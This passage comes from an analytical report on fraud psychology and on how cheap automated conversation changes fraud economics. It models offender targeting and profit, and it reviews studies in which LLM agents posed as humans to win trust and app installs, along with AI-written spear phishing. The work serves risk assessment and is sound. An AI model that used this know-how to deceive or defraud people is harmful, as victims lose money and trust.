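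| Asyalı and colleagues | Romance baiting | 26 training manuals | No |

All four accounts explain fraud by ordinary motives and habits rather than by stupidity. Stajano and Wilson also matched four of their principles (social compliance, herd, need and greed, and time) to factors in the Exeter report. The accounts differ most over pressure. In a short con, the offender tries to stop the victim from thinking. But for much of a romance-baiting fraud, offenders who follow the manuals leave decisions to the victim, who then experiences the investment as a free choice. A forecaster who assumes that all fraud works by pressure would therefore misjudge the type that costs victims most.

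### Common tactics and effective tactics

Offenders copy one another and legitimate advertisers, so a tactic can spread without anyone testing it. To check for this, the Exeter psychologists asked 219 people how they had reacted to scams. Victims and near-victims admitted to more errors of judgement than non-victims. But no single error distinguished the groups better than the others, not even the two that scam letters most often encourage, trusting authority and being carried away by desire. Victims may be easier to persuade in general, or people who have lost money may look for reasons afterwards.

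Manuals are even weaker evidence that the tactics work. Asyalı and colleagues began with 38 theories and kept the seven that best captured the tactics, so the good fit is partly a result of how they chose the theories. One manual mentions Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which ranks human needs from physical survival up to self-fulfilment. Its writer therefore knew some popular psychology, but the mention isn't evidence that the theory helps anyone steal. Most of the manuals were also aimed at Chinese victims, and it isn't known when any of them were written.

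Stajano and Wilson saw people hand over money and valuables, but a television programme shows the cons that work. When the team set up a fake recruitment agency to collect personal details, one woman, who worked with the police to help fraud victims, refused to give any that could compromise her. The producer cut her from the programme despite Wilson's protests.

Controlled experiments are scarce. In *The Psychology of Internet Fraud Victimisation*, Norris, Brookes and Dowell (2019) found 34 studies that tested a psychological theory of online fraud, only six of which focused on the fraudulent message. Seven years later, in *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, Hanoch and colleagues still described research on offenders' methods as "just emerging".

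The Exeter team's own experiment shows why it is difficult to identify the tactics that make people comply. The team posted 10,000 copies of a mock prize draw in eight versions, varying the size of the prize, how official the letter looked and whether it appealed to strong desires. Half the recipients saw immediately that it was research. The others saw the mock scam first and found the explanation only if they opened it. Recipients returned 422 usable questionnaires from the open version and 525 from the disguised one, so the apparent scam attracted more attention than a request for help with research. But the differences between the eight letters were small enough to be due to chance, and the plainest letter, with a moderate prize and no official marks, drew the most replies (148, compared with 109 to 128 for the others). The researchers could not ethically ask for money, so a returned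 questionnaire shows interest at most.

### Authority

People learn to obey officials and trust established firms, and offenders exploit this habit by imitating them. Pretext fraud depends on authority, and advance-fee letters use crests and seals to look official. In one of the televised cons, Wilson posed as a police officer and ordered a man who had come to buy a car to stay in his seat. Wilson then drove off in the car, and the man sat there for more than 20 minutes.

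The best-known experiments on obedience are Stanley Milgram's, in which a researcher told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. A 2014 synthesis of 21 versions of the experiment by Haslam and colleagues found that 43.6% of the 740 participants obeyed. Laboratory volunteers have more reason to trust a researcher than people have to trust an unexpected caller, so we can't assume the same rate applies to fraud.

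Evidence from fraud itself points the same way but is less exact. In one experiment that Norris and colleagues reviewed, university employees received fake emails from "Information Services" asking them to verify their accounts, and a credible source made the deception more effective. *The Cyberpsychology of Deception*, a review of 18 studies of actual victims, also identifies deference to authority as a recurring factor. In an earlier British survey, 32% of victims said they responded because the marketing looked legitimate and professional. In the staged call from a fictitious government agency in Chicago, half of the people who spoke to the agent complied, but there was no comparison call without the official title, so we can't tell how much the title contributed. The mock prize draw did compare materials with and without official symbols, and the symbols had no consistent effect on people's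 intention to respond.

Overall, the evidence that authority helps offenders is better than for most tactics. It is stronger for obtaining information than for obtaining money.

### Urgency

A deadline leaves victims less time to check a claim or ask someone else. According to research that Stajano and Wilson cite, people under time pressure also reason less and rely more on feeling. Deadlines matter most in pretext fraud, where a single call to the real bank would end the deception. Long frauds cannot rely on urgency for months, but offenders often add it at the end, for example by saying an investment is available only briefly.

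Norris and colleagues describe a study of 321 students in which messages that demanded a quick reply drew more responses than less urgent ones. Mistakes such as bad grammar reduced responses because they made readers pay attention. In marketing, a 2022 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) by Barton and colleagues covered 416 effects of scarcity and found that it modestly raised people's intention to buy. But intending to buy a scarce product differs from sending savings to a stranger, and clicking on a link requires no immediate payment. The evidence that urgency works is therefore reasonable for phishing but thin for large payments.

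### Large promised rewards

A large prize distracts people from asking whether it exists, and it can make payment seem sensible even to someone who has doubts. The Exeter psychologists found that some victims had noticed something wrong but treated the payment as a long-odds gamble. If the fee is £20 and the prize is £50,000, paying is worthwhile on average when the offer has more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of being genuine. A person could be 99.9% sure that the letter was a fraud and still decide to pay. In advance-fee fraud, whether people pay is therefore a better measure of harm than whether they believe the offer.

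Rewards matter in investment fraud as well. One man interviewed in Exeter had lost about £6,000 after a racing tipster promised him a profit of £250,000. He paid half of the £6,000 to the tipster and lost the other half on bets.

The experimental evidence is weaker than the stories. When people knew from the start that the mock prize draw was research, a larger prize made them say they were more likely to respond, mainly if they had responded to a scam before. Among those who first saw it as a real offer, the size of the prize had no overall effect. The psychologists concluded that people expect prize size to influence them more than it does. Studies that ask people to imagine receiving a scam may therefore be misleading. But every version of the letter promised a prize, so the experiment can't show what happens without one.

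### Liking and intimacy

Romance fraud and romance baiting depend on affection. Asyalı and colleagues explain how that affection grows partly through social penetration theory, which holds that people become close by gradually revealing more about themselves. The offender discloses invented troubles and the victim responds with real ones. The offender is also always available and attentive, which makes the relationship feel secure. The criminal's unconditional approval also drew victims in, according to a summary of another set of 20 interviews, reposted by the SCARS Institute, a website about romance scams. Some victims could not let go of the relationship even when they believed it was a scam.

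In older romance frauds, the offender typically invents a crisis and asks for help, whereas in romance baiting the offender claims the payment will benefit the victim or the couple. Asyalı and colleagues found attachment tactics only in the trust-building stage, which suggests that offenders use affection to get the victim to listen, then obtain the money by promising success.

General research offers limited support for the idea that intimacy makes people comply. A 1996 meta-analysis of 69 studies by Gordon found that flattery and similar behaviour made people like the flatterer more, but the liking did not necessarily bring rewards. Most such experiments are brief, and no ethics board would let researchers reproduce a romance fraud that lasts for months. The evidence that intimacy works comes mainly from victims' accounts. Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues, in *What do we know about online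 romance fraud studies?*, found that Whitty's model dominates this research and that almost all the data on victims come from the Global North. Intimacy is probably essential to these frauds, because without it victims would have no reason to trust the offender, but nobody knows how many more people would pay if offenders showed more warmth or attention.

### Small early commitments

People who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one, perhaps because the first agreement changes how they see themselves or the person asking. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. In romance baiting, offenders may ask for a gift as a test, then suggest a small investment and let the victim withdraw an apparent profit. Advance-fee fraudsters start by asking for a small fee.

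In several meta-analyses, the average correlation (r) between receiving the small request first and complying later was about 0.15 to 0.17. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The technique therefore accounts for 2% to 3% of the variation in compliance (the square of r). If half of all participants complied, an r of 0.16 would mean that about 58% complied after the small request and 42% without it. In one meta-analysis, nearly half the studies found no effect or the opposite effect.

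Many experiments have also tested two related techniques. The low-ball technique secures agreement and then worsens the terms, much as an advance-fee fraudster adds a customs charge after the victim has paid a "release tax". Burger and Caputo's 2015 meta-analysis found an effect size of r = 0.16. The door-in-the-face technique starts with an excessive request and retreats to a smaller one. A 2012 meta-analysis by Feeley and colleagues found that it increases verbal agreement but has no statistically significant effect on what people then do, so an assessor who counted promises to pay would overestimate its effect.

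These experiments measure compliance properly, but mostly with harmless requests. In a real fraud, small steps also filter out people who refuse the first request. The victims who remain may have been readier to pay from the start, so growing payments don't prove that the early ones caused the later ones. Letting a victim withdraw money also provides false evidence that the trading platform is genuine.

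### Sunk costs

Money that a person has spent and can't recover is a sunk cost. It should not affect the next decision, but people often keep spending to justify what they have already lost. Exploiting this tendency matters most in advance-fee fraud and in the last stage of romance baiting, when victims pay "taxes" to release a balance that doesn't exist.

One man told the Exeter interviewers that he had spent £10 on a premium-rate call to claim a prize, then paid about £2.50 for postage on a cheap music player. The researchers acknowledge that the second payment was in one sense rational. The £10 was already gone, and the player was worth more than £2.50. Someone who expects £100,000 and has already paid £5,000 in fees may likewise think another £500 is a small price. That reasoning depends on a false belief about the prize, but it could lead the person to pay even without any wish to justify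 the first £5,000. Whitty's near wins are a third possible explanation for why people keep paying.

Records kept by mail-fraud offenders show that payments became more frequent as victims continued. All of these explanations could account for that pattern, but so could offenders writing more often to people who paid. Sunk costs are a plausible reason for repeated payments, but the evidence from fraud is weak because no study separates their effect from that of continued belief in the reward.

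### Secrecy and isolation

Offenders ask victims for secrecy because a friend who hears about a fraud can end it. They do this particularly in advance-fee frauds that involve supposedly illicit funds, where victims also fear incriminating themselves. One man lost £20,000 in a con involving "cancelled" banknotes, and the police told him that few people report it. Some victims keep the offer secret without being asked. The Exeter psychologists were struck by how many avoided mentioning it to family, as if they suspected their family would advise against it.

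Experiments on conformity show how much a second opinion can matter. In Solomon Asch's studies, participants judged the length of lines after hearing several people working for the researcher all give the same wrong answer. Participants gave that answer about a third of the time, but only 5% to 10% of the time when one other person disagreed with the group. Bond's 2005 meta-analysis of 125 such studies found an average effect of 0.89 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology. In one of Milgram's experiments, full obedience fell from 65% to 10% when two other people refused to continue. An investment chat group full of the offender's accomplices recreates Asch's unanimous majority.

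Applying the findings of these experiments to fraud requires inference. Among known victims of mail fraud, those who often saw friends and family reported as many incidents as those who saw them less. This fits the idea that social contact protects people only if they talk about the offer, but no experiment has assigned some people to consult a friend and measured the effect on real payments.

### How small average effects can produce large losses

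An average effect that looks negligible in a laboratory can matter when offenders try a tactic on many people. Raising compliance from 42% to 58% multiplies the odds of compliance by about 1.9. If 1% of a million people would pay without the tactic and the same multiplier applies, about 1.9% would pay with it. That is roughly 9,000 more victims, who would lose $39 million at Gallup's mean loss of $4,371. This is only an illustration, because nobody has established that the effect is as large for frauds most people ignore as for requests that half of them accept.

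A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose 1% of the million are highly persuadable, a tactic raises the share of them who pay from 10% to 30%, and nobody else ever pays. Across the whole million, the share who pay rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, which triples the number of victims from 1,000 to 3,000. An experiment with 500 people in each group would probably miss this effect, because the expected difference between the groups is only about one payment.

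Persuadable people also select themselves by replying. If 80% of them answer the first message, compared with 5% of everyone else, 57,500 people reply and 8,000 of them, or 14%, are persuadable. The tactic's average effect among those who reply is 14 times as large as in the whole population, and the offender saves labour by ignoring everyone who doesn't reply. The mock prize draw gives this some support. The roughly 15% of respondents who had answered a scam before were more inclined to respond than the others, whichever letter they received, and this difference was larger than any effect of the wording.

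Small effects can accumulate over a long fraud. If a victim has to agree to five requests in turn, and a tactic raises agreement from 42% to 58% each time, the share who agree to all five rises from 1.3% to 6.6%. The real gain would be smaller, because people who have agreed four times need less persuading.

### What automation changes for each tactic

Automation could reduce the labour a tactic requires per person, or it could make the tactic stronger, so that a larger share of people comply than would with a competent human offender. The judgements below are inferred from evidence on human offenders. Experiments with AI persuaders can test the judgements about strength.

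| Tactic | Effect of automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Cheaper | Software can hold fluent official conversations in many languages, but a competent impostor already sounds convincing. |
| Urgency | Neither | A deadline takes one sentence to write, and its effect doesn't depend on who writes it. |
| Large promised rewards | Neither | Promising more costs nothing, and a larger prize had no overall effect in the more realistic version of the letter experiment. |
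| Liking and intimacy | Cheaper, and possibly stronger | Months of attentive conversation take a great deal of labour. An agent could also reply at any hour and keep track of everything the victim has said. |
| Small early commitments | Cheaper | An agent can manage many small steps with many people, but nothing suggests that a step has more effect when software proposes it. |
| Sunk costs | Cheaper | The pressure comes from what the victim has already paid. Automation only makes it easier to keep asking. |
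| Secrecy and isolation | Cheaper, and possibly stronger | One operator could run a whole group of false friends or investors who agree with one another, and constant company might replace the people who would object. |

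## Calculating what cheap automated conversation changes

Automation makes most tactics cheaper, so a forecaster needs to know how many more victims a given saving would produce. A 2012 model by Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, suggests that cutting the cost of a conversation to a hundredth would often produce far fewer than a hundred times as many victims. It also shows when the increase could be very large.

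### How an offender chooses whom to pursue

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley starts from the fact that offenders waste effort on people who never pay. Suppose an offender can reach N people. A share d of them, called the victim density, are viable targets, meaning people the fraud would get money from. Pursuing a viable target brings a net gain of G. Pursuing anyone else costs C, mostly in labour, and brings nothing. Someone who believes the story for weeks but then refuses to pay is not a viable target, and the offender loses the labour spent on them.

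Offenders can't see who is viable, but they have clues, such as where people live or how they reply. Herley combines the clues into a score and assumes that the offender pursues everyone who scores above some threshold. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable targets whom the offender pursues. The false positive rate, fp, is the share of everyone else whom the offender pursues. The offender therefore gains G from N·d·tp people and loses C on N·(1 − d)·fp people:

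expected return = N × (d·tp·G − (1 − d)·fp·C)

An offender who pursues everyone has tp = fp = 1, so the return is positive only if d·G > (1 − d)·C, or equivalently d > C/(G + C). If a wasted conversation costs $20 and a successful one brings in $2,000, more than 1 person in 101 has to be viable.

At lower densities the offender has to be selective. Lowering the threshold slightly adds some viable targets and some others. The change pays as long as the extra gain, d·G times the increase in tp, exceeds the extra cost, (1 − d)·C times the increase in fp. The best threshold is where the two are equal:

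increase in tp ÷ increase in fp = ((1 − d)/d) × (C/G)

The left side is the slope of the curve that plots tp against fp as the threshold falls. The curve is steep at first, when the offender adds only the most promising people, and then flattens. A high value on the right side means the offender should stop early and leave most of the viable targets alone.

### Why an implausible opening message can pay

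Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, so the costs of an advance-fee fraud begin when people reply. The wording of the first message does most of the sorting, because it determines who replies. Herley noted that 51% of the advance-fee emails on one website that collects them mentioned Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named another West African country. A story so widely known as a scam puts off nearly everyone who would have backed out later. It also loses some people who would have paid, but this can be worthwhile. The numbers in this example are invented:

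| | Plausible message | Implausible message |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 500 |
| People who eventually pay $2,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Profit if each wasted conversation costs $20 | $2,000 | $91,000 |
| Profit if each wasted conversation costs $0.20 | $198,000 | $99,900 |

With human labour, the implausible message earns far more despite finding half as many victims. When conversation is cheap, the plausible one wins.

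Herley's explanation fits the emails, but that does not prove that offenders reason this way. They may copy messages that seem to have worked for others, which would also produce thousands of similar stories about Nigeria. There is better evidence that offenders sort people after the first reply. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations and found that staff drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts.

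### A hundredfold cut in cost

To calculate how many people an offender pursues, we need to know how well the scores separate viable targets from everyone else. Herley's example uses two bell curves of equal width, one for each group, with the average score of viable targets higher by μ. If μ is 1.81, a randomly chosen viable target outranks a randomly chosen non-viable one 90% of the time. (The paper prints 1.18, which appears to be a misprint, since that value would give about 80%.)

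Suppose d is 0.1% and G is $2,000. If C is $20, the best slope is (0.999/0.001) × (20/2,000), or about 10. With these curves, the threshold for a given slope is μ/2 + ln(slope)/μ, which here is 0.91 + 1.27 = 2.18. About 1.5% of non-viable targets and 36% of viable ones score above that threshold. If C falls to $0.20, the best slope falls to 0.1 and the threshold to −0.36.

| | C = $20 | C = $0.20 |
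|---|---|---|
| Share of viable targets pursued | 36% | 98.5% |
| Share of non-viable targets pursued | 1.5% | 64% |
| Victims per million people | 358 | 985 |
| Non-viable targets pursued per million people | 14,800 | 642,000 |
| Offender's profit per million people | $421,000 | $1.84 million |

Cutting the cost of a conversation a hundredfold yields 2.75 times as many victims. The increase is limited because only 1,000 people in each million are viable, even if conversations are free, and an offender who pays $20 per conversation already finds the 358 who are easiest to recognise. Profit rises more, by a factor of 4.4, because the offender also spends less on conversations that fail.

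The small increase depends on the offender being good at sorting people. The same calculation gives very different results for other levels of accuracy:

| Chance that a viable target outranks a non-viable one | Victims per million at $20 | Victims per million at $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 358 | 985 |
| 95% | 569 | 984 |
| 99% | 828 | 990 |

An offender who is bad at sorting viable targets from the rest can hardly operate with human labour, but can pursue nearly everyone when conversation is cheap. The 70% row may be realistic for an offender who has only a list of names and some personal details. Even with 150 facts about each household, the model of Chinese fraud victims reached only 58%. Replies to a first message probably reveal much more, so 90% is plausible for an established fraud in which people select themselves by answering. The frauds that thrive today are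 probably those where sorting works well or viable targets are common. Cheaper conversation should therefore increase existing frauds moderately and make it possible to run others that nobody bothers with now.

The size of the gain matters too. If the fraud brings in $100 instead of $2,000, cutting the cost of a conversation from $20 to $0.20 raises the number of victims per million from about 22 to 700. The best threshold depends on the ratio of C to G, so an offender can run a $20 fraud with $0.20 conversations as selectively as a $2,000 fraud with $20 conversations.

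Human offenders may also be more cautious than the formula implies. Herley points out that a strategy can be profitable on average and still ruin someone who runs out of money first. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 attempts will all fail, which would cost $20,000 at $20 per attempt but $200 at $0.20. Herley suggests replacing C/G in the slope formula with 1/20 for an offender who needs a success about every 20 attempts. In the main example, that would leave about 105 victims per million before automation, and automation would increase the number more than ninefold, to 985.

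### Labour after the first reply

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) applied Herley's argument to LLMs in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*. They argued that scams run by people are limited by the labour of persuading those who reply to send money, not by a shortage of replies, and that an LLM can do this work for hundreds or thousands of people at once. They therefore thought that the many people testing whether chatbots could write better phishing emails were missing the main risk. Herley had made a similar distinction in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, between attacks whose cost hardly grows with the number of targets and attacks that take effort for each one.

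Measured costs support the first part of this argument, that conversation has become very cheap. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten commercial and open models play the seller in a marketplace scam that offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee of $70, or $35 now and $35 later. Running both sides of 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or 1.5 cents each. At that cost, a scammer who talked to everyone who asked about the furniture would profit if more than about 1 in 2,300 sent $35. If a person earning $5.47 an hour spent 15 minutes on each conversation instead, more than 1 in 27 would have to send $35 for the scam to profit.

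Squire's figures leave out the cost of creating accounts and moving money. The buyers were also language models, so the figures can help estimate C but not d. Most of the conversations that ended in payment did so by the third turn, whereas romance baiting can take months, and a model has to process more text as a conversation gets longer.

Phone calls cost more than text. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, put the average cost at under $0.75 per successful scam. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) estimated between $0.50 and $1.16, with the higher figure for warier victims. Both are costs per success, so each attempt cost less. The $0.20 in the worked example is therefore reasonable for a short fraud. The $20 pays for about three hours and forty minutes of work at $5.47 an hour, which is plausible for a fraud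 that takes several days of messages.

Automating only the first message has less effect. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that generating a personalised email costs between $0.002 and $0.004. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) calculated whether such emails would be profitable. A human expert took half an hour to write one, while their AI system cost about five cents and took a minute of someone's time. Slightly more than half of recipients clicked in either case. The researchers assumed that 2.35% of clicks would bring in $136 each, so each email earned about $1.70. At $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage, the expert's email cost $2.74 and lost the offender about a dollar. The automated email cost about 14 cents, including labour.

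Heiding and colleagues also estimated that building the system would cost $16,120, which an offender would recover after emailing about 10,200 people, or between 2,900 and 54,000 with other conversion rates. They took these rates from legitimate marketing, because nobody had a credible figure for phishing, and they left out the time needed to turn a click into money. If a person earning the average American wage of $34.55 an hour spent ten minutes on each click, the follow-up would cost $3.10 per email and turn the profit into a loss. This supports Schneier and Raghavan's view that the labour after the first response is the more important cost to watch.

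### When AI raises the victim density

Schneier and Raghavan also expected more people to fall for a subtle and flexible scammer than for a story about a Nigerian king. In Herley's terms, this is a rise in d, so the number of victims could exceed the present number of viable targets. The table compares the effects of a higher d and lower costs, keeping the other assumptions of the worked example.

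| Victims per million people | C = $20 | C = $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.1% | 358 | 985 |
| d = 0.3% | 1,789 | 2,992 |

Tripling the density at the same cost produces five times as many victims, a larger increase than a hundredfold cut in cost produces. The number of victims more than triples because a higher density makes it worthwhile to pursue less promising people, so the offender finds 60% of viable targets instead of 36%. In one of Herley's examples, where G is nine times C, a fall in density from 10% to 1% cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24, so a rise from 1% to 10% would multiply it by 24.

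The table may overstate the effect of a higher density because it is based on the assumption that newly viable people are as easy to recognise as those who were already viable. If AI wins over people who look sceptical, their scores will resemble those of people who never pay, and the offender will sort less accurately.

AI could raise the density of viable victims by choosing a suitable story for each target, even if it were no more persuasive than a skilled person. Herley showed that variety among potential victims protects them. Suppose that 1% of people are viable and the same story works on all of them. In the example where G is nine times C, the offender pursues 34% of the viable people. If they fall into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different story, the density for any one story is 0.05%, and the offender pursues about 2% of the viable people. An agent that learns a little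 about each person before picking a story could treat the 20 groups as one.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, make a similar argument about cyberattacks. Attackers have had to choose between attacking many people and tailoring an attack to a few, because tailoring takes human effort. Carlini and colleagues expect LLMs to remove the need to choose. They add that occasional errors matter little to a criminal, since an attack that fails 10% of the time loses only 10% of its value. The same reasoning applies to fraud, but their experiments concern stolen data and software rather than conversations with victims, so they do not measure the size of the effect on fraud. They also found some of the attacks still too expensive to use widely.

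Assessors should therefore estimate changes in cost and in density separately. They can estimate the cost from a price list and some trial conversations. Estimating the density requires experiments with people or data from actual frauds, because only these can show whether people who would have refused a human offender comply with an AI.

### Four predictions from lower costs

If conversation becomes much cheaper, offenders have less reason to drive away people who might back out later. The stories in opening messages should therefore become more plausible, especially in advance-fee fraud, where they have been the most far-fetched. Better writing alone would not confirm this, since an offender can use an LLM to correct the grammar of a ridiculous story. Offenders who still answer replies by hand will probably keep using implausible stories.

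Automated conversation should make smaller sums worth pursuing for offenders. Today, a fraud that takes $50 from each victim has to work within minutes, as a fake shop does. With automation, an offender could spend days winning someone's trust for the same $50. The average loss per victim could then fall even as total losses rise. Because people seldom report small losses, complaint data would miss much of the increase.

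Fraud should become profitable in more languages. Hiring and training people who can converse convincingly in a language is a fixed cost, which protects its speakers if they are few or poor. In the worked example, 200,000 reachable speakers would bring a profit of about $84,000 with human labour, before the cost of recruiting anyone who speaks the language. With automated conversation they would bring about $368,000, and no recruitment would be needed if the model already works in the language. Growth in conversational fraud among people previously reached only by crude mass mailings would support this prediction.

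People who never pay would probably face much more nuisance. In the worked example, the number of non-viable targets drawn into a conversation rises 43-fold, while the number of victims less than triples. A count of scam conversations would therefore greatly exaggerate the growth in losses. Deliberately wasting offenders' time would also become less effective, because each wasted conversation would cost them cents instead of taking hours of their time.

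The share of conversations that end in payment can help distinguish lower costs from a higher density. With C at $20, the share is about 1 in 42. When only the cost falls, it drops to 1 in 650, because the offender pursues many more unpromising people. When only the density triples, it rises to 1 in 34. An investigator with a fraud group's chat records from before and after it adopted AI could check which had happened.

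### Competition and growing wariness

Herley's model has a single offender and a fixed density, but real offenders compete for the same people, and people learn to be wary. If cheap conversation made people wary enough to halve the density to 0.05%, an offender paying $0.20 would find 482 victims per million, only 35% more than the original 358. Wariness would then cancel most of the effect of the lower cost.

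Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, went further and argued that making phishing easier reduces the total amount stolen. They compared phishing to fishing in open waters. The money available to phishers replenishes slowly, and each theft reduces it by at least the amount stolen, since victims guard the rest more carefully. As total phishing effort grows, the amount that can be stolen sustainably rises and then falls. Nobody can keep newcomers out, so they keep arriving until the average phisher earns no more than in other available work. An easier method attracts more effort, which depletes the available money further. On this view, a rising number of phishing emails indicates that phishers are struggling.

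Whether this applies to conversational fraud depends on how much the work costs initially. Suppose offenders take an average of $100 per hour of work, minus $1 for every 1,000 hours that all of them work in total. More offenders join until an hour of work brings in only what it costs.

| Cost per hour | Total hours | Total taken |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20,000 | $1.6 million |
| $50 | 50,000 | $2.5 million |
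| $10 | 90,000 | $0.9 million |

A fall in cost from $80 to $50 raises the total, and a further fall to $10 reduces it. Herley and Florêncio say that offenders will not reach the falling part of the curve if the effort required would cost more than the largest possible catch. They thought this unlikely for phishing, partly because a survey had found that 66% of people had already received phishing emails.

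Frauds that require weeks of attentive conversation are a better candidate for the exception, because labour is their main cost and few people have encountered them yet. If they are the exception, losses would rise as costs fell, and might decline later once most people had learned to distrust friendly strangers. No one knows how long that would take. Herley and Florêncio note that 17th-century privateers exhausted their excess profits within four years, but the pool of savings is much larger and new adults add to it every year.

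### Moving money and cheap labour

Offenders also need accounts that can receive payments and pass them on before a bank intervenes. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) summarises research on cybercrime showing that the accounts, traffic and infrastructure used to start attacks are cheap and easy to expand, while ways of cashing out are scarce and slow to expand. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gives the example of money mules, people who pass on stolen funds, often unwittingly. An offender can use each mule only once or twice before banks start reversing the transfers.

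If an offender in the worked example could process only 500 payments per million people contacted, cheaper conversation would raise the number of victims from 358 to 500 instead of 985. The offender would then want to reserve that capacity for the victims who could pay most, contrary to the prediction that smaller losses become worth pursuing. That prediction is therefore most likely to hold for payments that are easy to receive, such as small transfers through consumer apps. Cryptocurrency makes it easier to receive larger sums as well.

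Finally, the saving depends on what offenders pay for labour now. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 that trafficked workers still cost less than access to commercial models, though prices have been falling. If coerced labour already keeps the cost of a wasted conversation to $2, the offender in the worked example finds 818 victims per million, and cutting the cost to $0.20 adds only 20% more victims. The largest increases should come from offenders without captive workers, such as small groups and individuals who can't spare hours for people who may never pay.

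## Reading the experiments in which AI deceives or persuades people

Experiments on people can show whether AI raises the victim density, but they cover the stages of fraud very unevenly. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that more than 80,000 people have taken part in studies of AI influence by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, whereas the most direct test of trust-building in a fraud had 22 participants.

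### Seven days of trust-building

Gressel and colleagues interviewed insiders and also tested whether an LLM agent could win a stranger's confidence within a week. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online and that each of them would text with two people, but one of these partners was an LLM agent posing as a person. Participants spent at least 15 minutes a day writing to each partner on WhatsApp. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on fraudsters' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

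*AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports results from the 22 people who finished the study, out of 32 who enrolled. On average, they rated their trust in the LLM at 3.78 out of 5 and their trust in the human at 3.31. If people trusted both kinds of partner equally, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). The LLM's lead was clearest in emotional trust and felt connection, and it was not statistically significant for reliability. Participants also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the LLM.

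The compliance result is less certain. The LLM persuaded 46% of participants (about 10 people) to install its app, and the human persuaded 18% (about 4). Every participant received both requests, so only those who accepted exactly one help show which partner was more persuasive. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be equally likely to have accepted either request. Suppose the 4 who installed the human's app all installed the LLM's too. Then 6 people installed only the LLM's app and nobody installed only the human's, and the chance of a split that lopsided in either direction is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.03. If fewer people installed both apps, the evidence is weaker.

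| Installed both apps | Only the LLM's | Only the human's | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report only the two percentages, not how many people installed both apps. The p-value would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if everyone who installed the less popular app also installed the other. If the two decisions were unrelated, about two people would have installed both. The real number is probably somewhat higher, because people who agree to one request tend to be more willing to agree to another.

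The requests also differed. Greenberg reports that the human suggested a puzzle game, while the LLM asked participants to try a productivity app that it claimed to have coded. Some people would try a new friend's app as a personal favour but ignore a suggested game. The researchers used different apps so that participants wouldn't notice two identical requests, but they could have balanced out the difference by having the partners swap apps for half the participants.

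The human partners were not as skilled as professional fraudsters either. Greenberg repeats a description of the human as an expert in romance scams, but according to the paper the partners came from a university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary work. Real offenders have months of practice. But they also handle dozens of conversations at once, so they may be no more attentive than a busy university employee. Much of the LLM's advantage could come from always having time to reply, and it would keep that advantage in real fraud.

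The 46% rate is also not a forecast of how many people would pay. The participants had agreed to keep talking for a week, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time. Counting the 10 people who withdrew as refusals lowers the rates to 31% and 13%. Nobody risked any money, although installing an app is a realistic step in romance baiting because the fake trading platform may be an app.

The LLM obtained 2.5 times as many installations as the human, but the sample was too small to rule out either no advantage or a fivefold one or more. An assessor can use the ratio for a pessimistic scenario. In the worked example with conversations at $0.20, a victim density of 0.1% gave 985 victims per million people, and multiplying the density by 2.5 raises that to about 2,490. The central forecast should keep the density unchanged until a larger trial repeats the result. Such a trial could find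 a bigger effect, since the agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model that newer ones have far surpassed.

Only one participant worked out unaided that a partner was an AI. Once the researchers revealed that one of each participant's two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one, whereas guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It could also mean that the clues were there from the start and participants had no reason to look for them. But choosing between two partners is easier than judging a single stranger, so this result doesn't measure how well a suspicious person would do at that harder task.

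### Phishing emails

Experiments on one-off deception mostly test the contact stage. The click rates in the previous section's profit calculation came from a 2024 trial by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, which is now mainly of historical interest because its models are so old. The researchers divided 101 volunteers into four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click on a link. The rate was 54% both for emails by human experts and for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person had corrected.

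AI and experts tied, but with only about 25 people in each group, the AI could really be nearly 30 percentage points better or worse than the experts. The gap between personalised and ordinary emails is too large to be due to chance.

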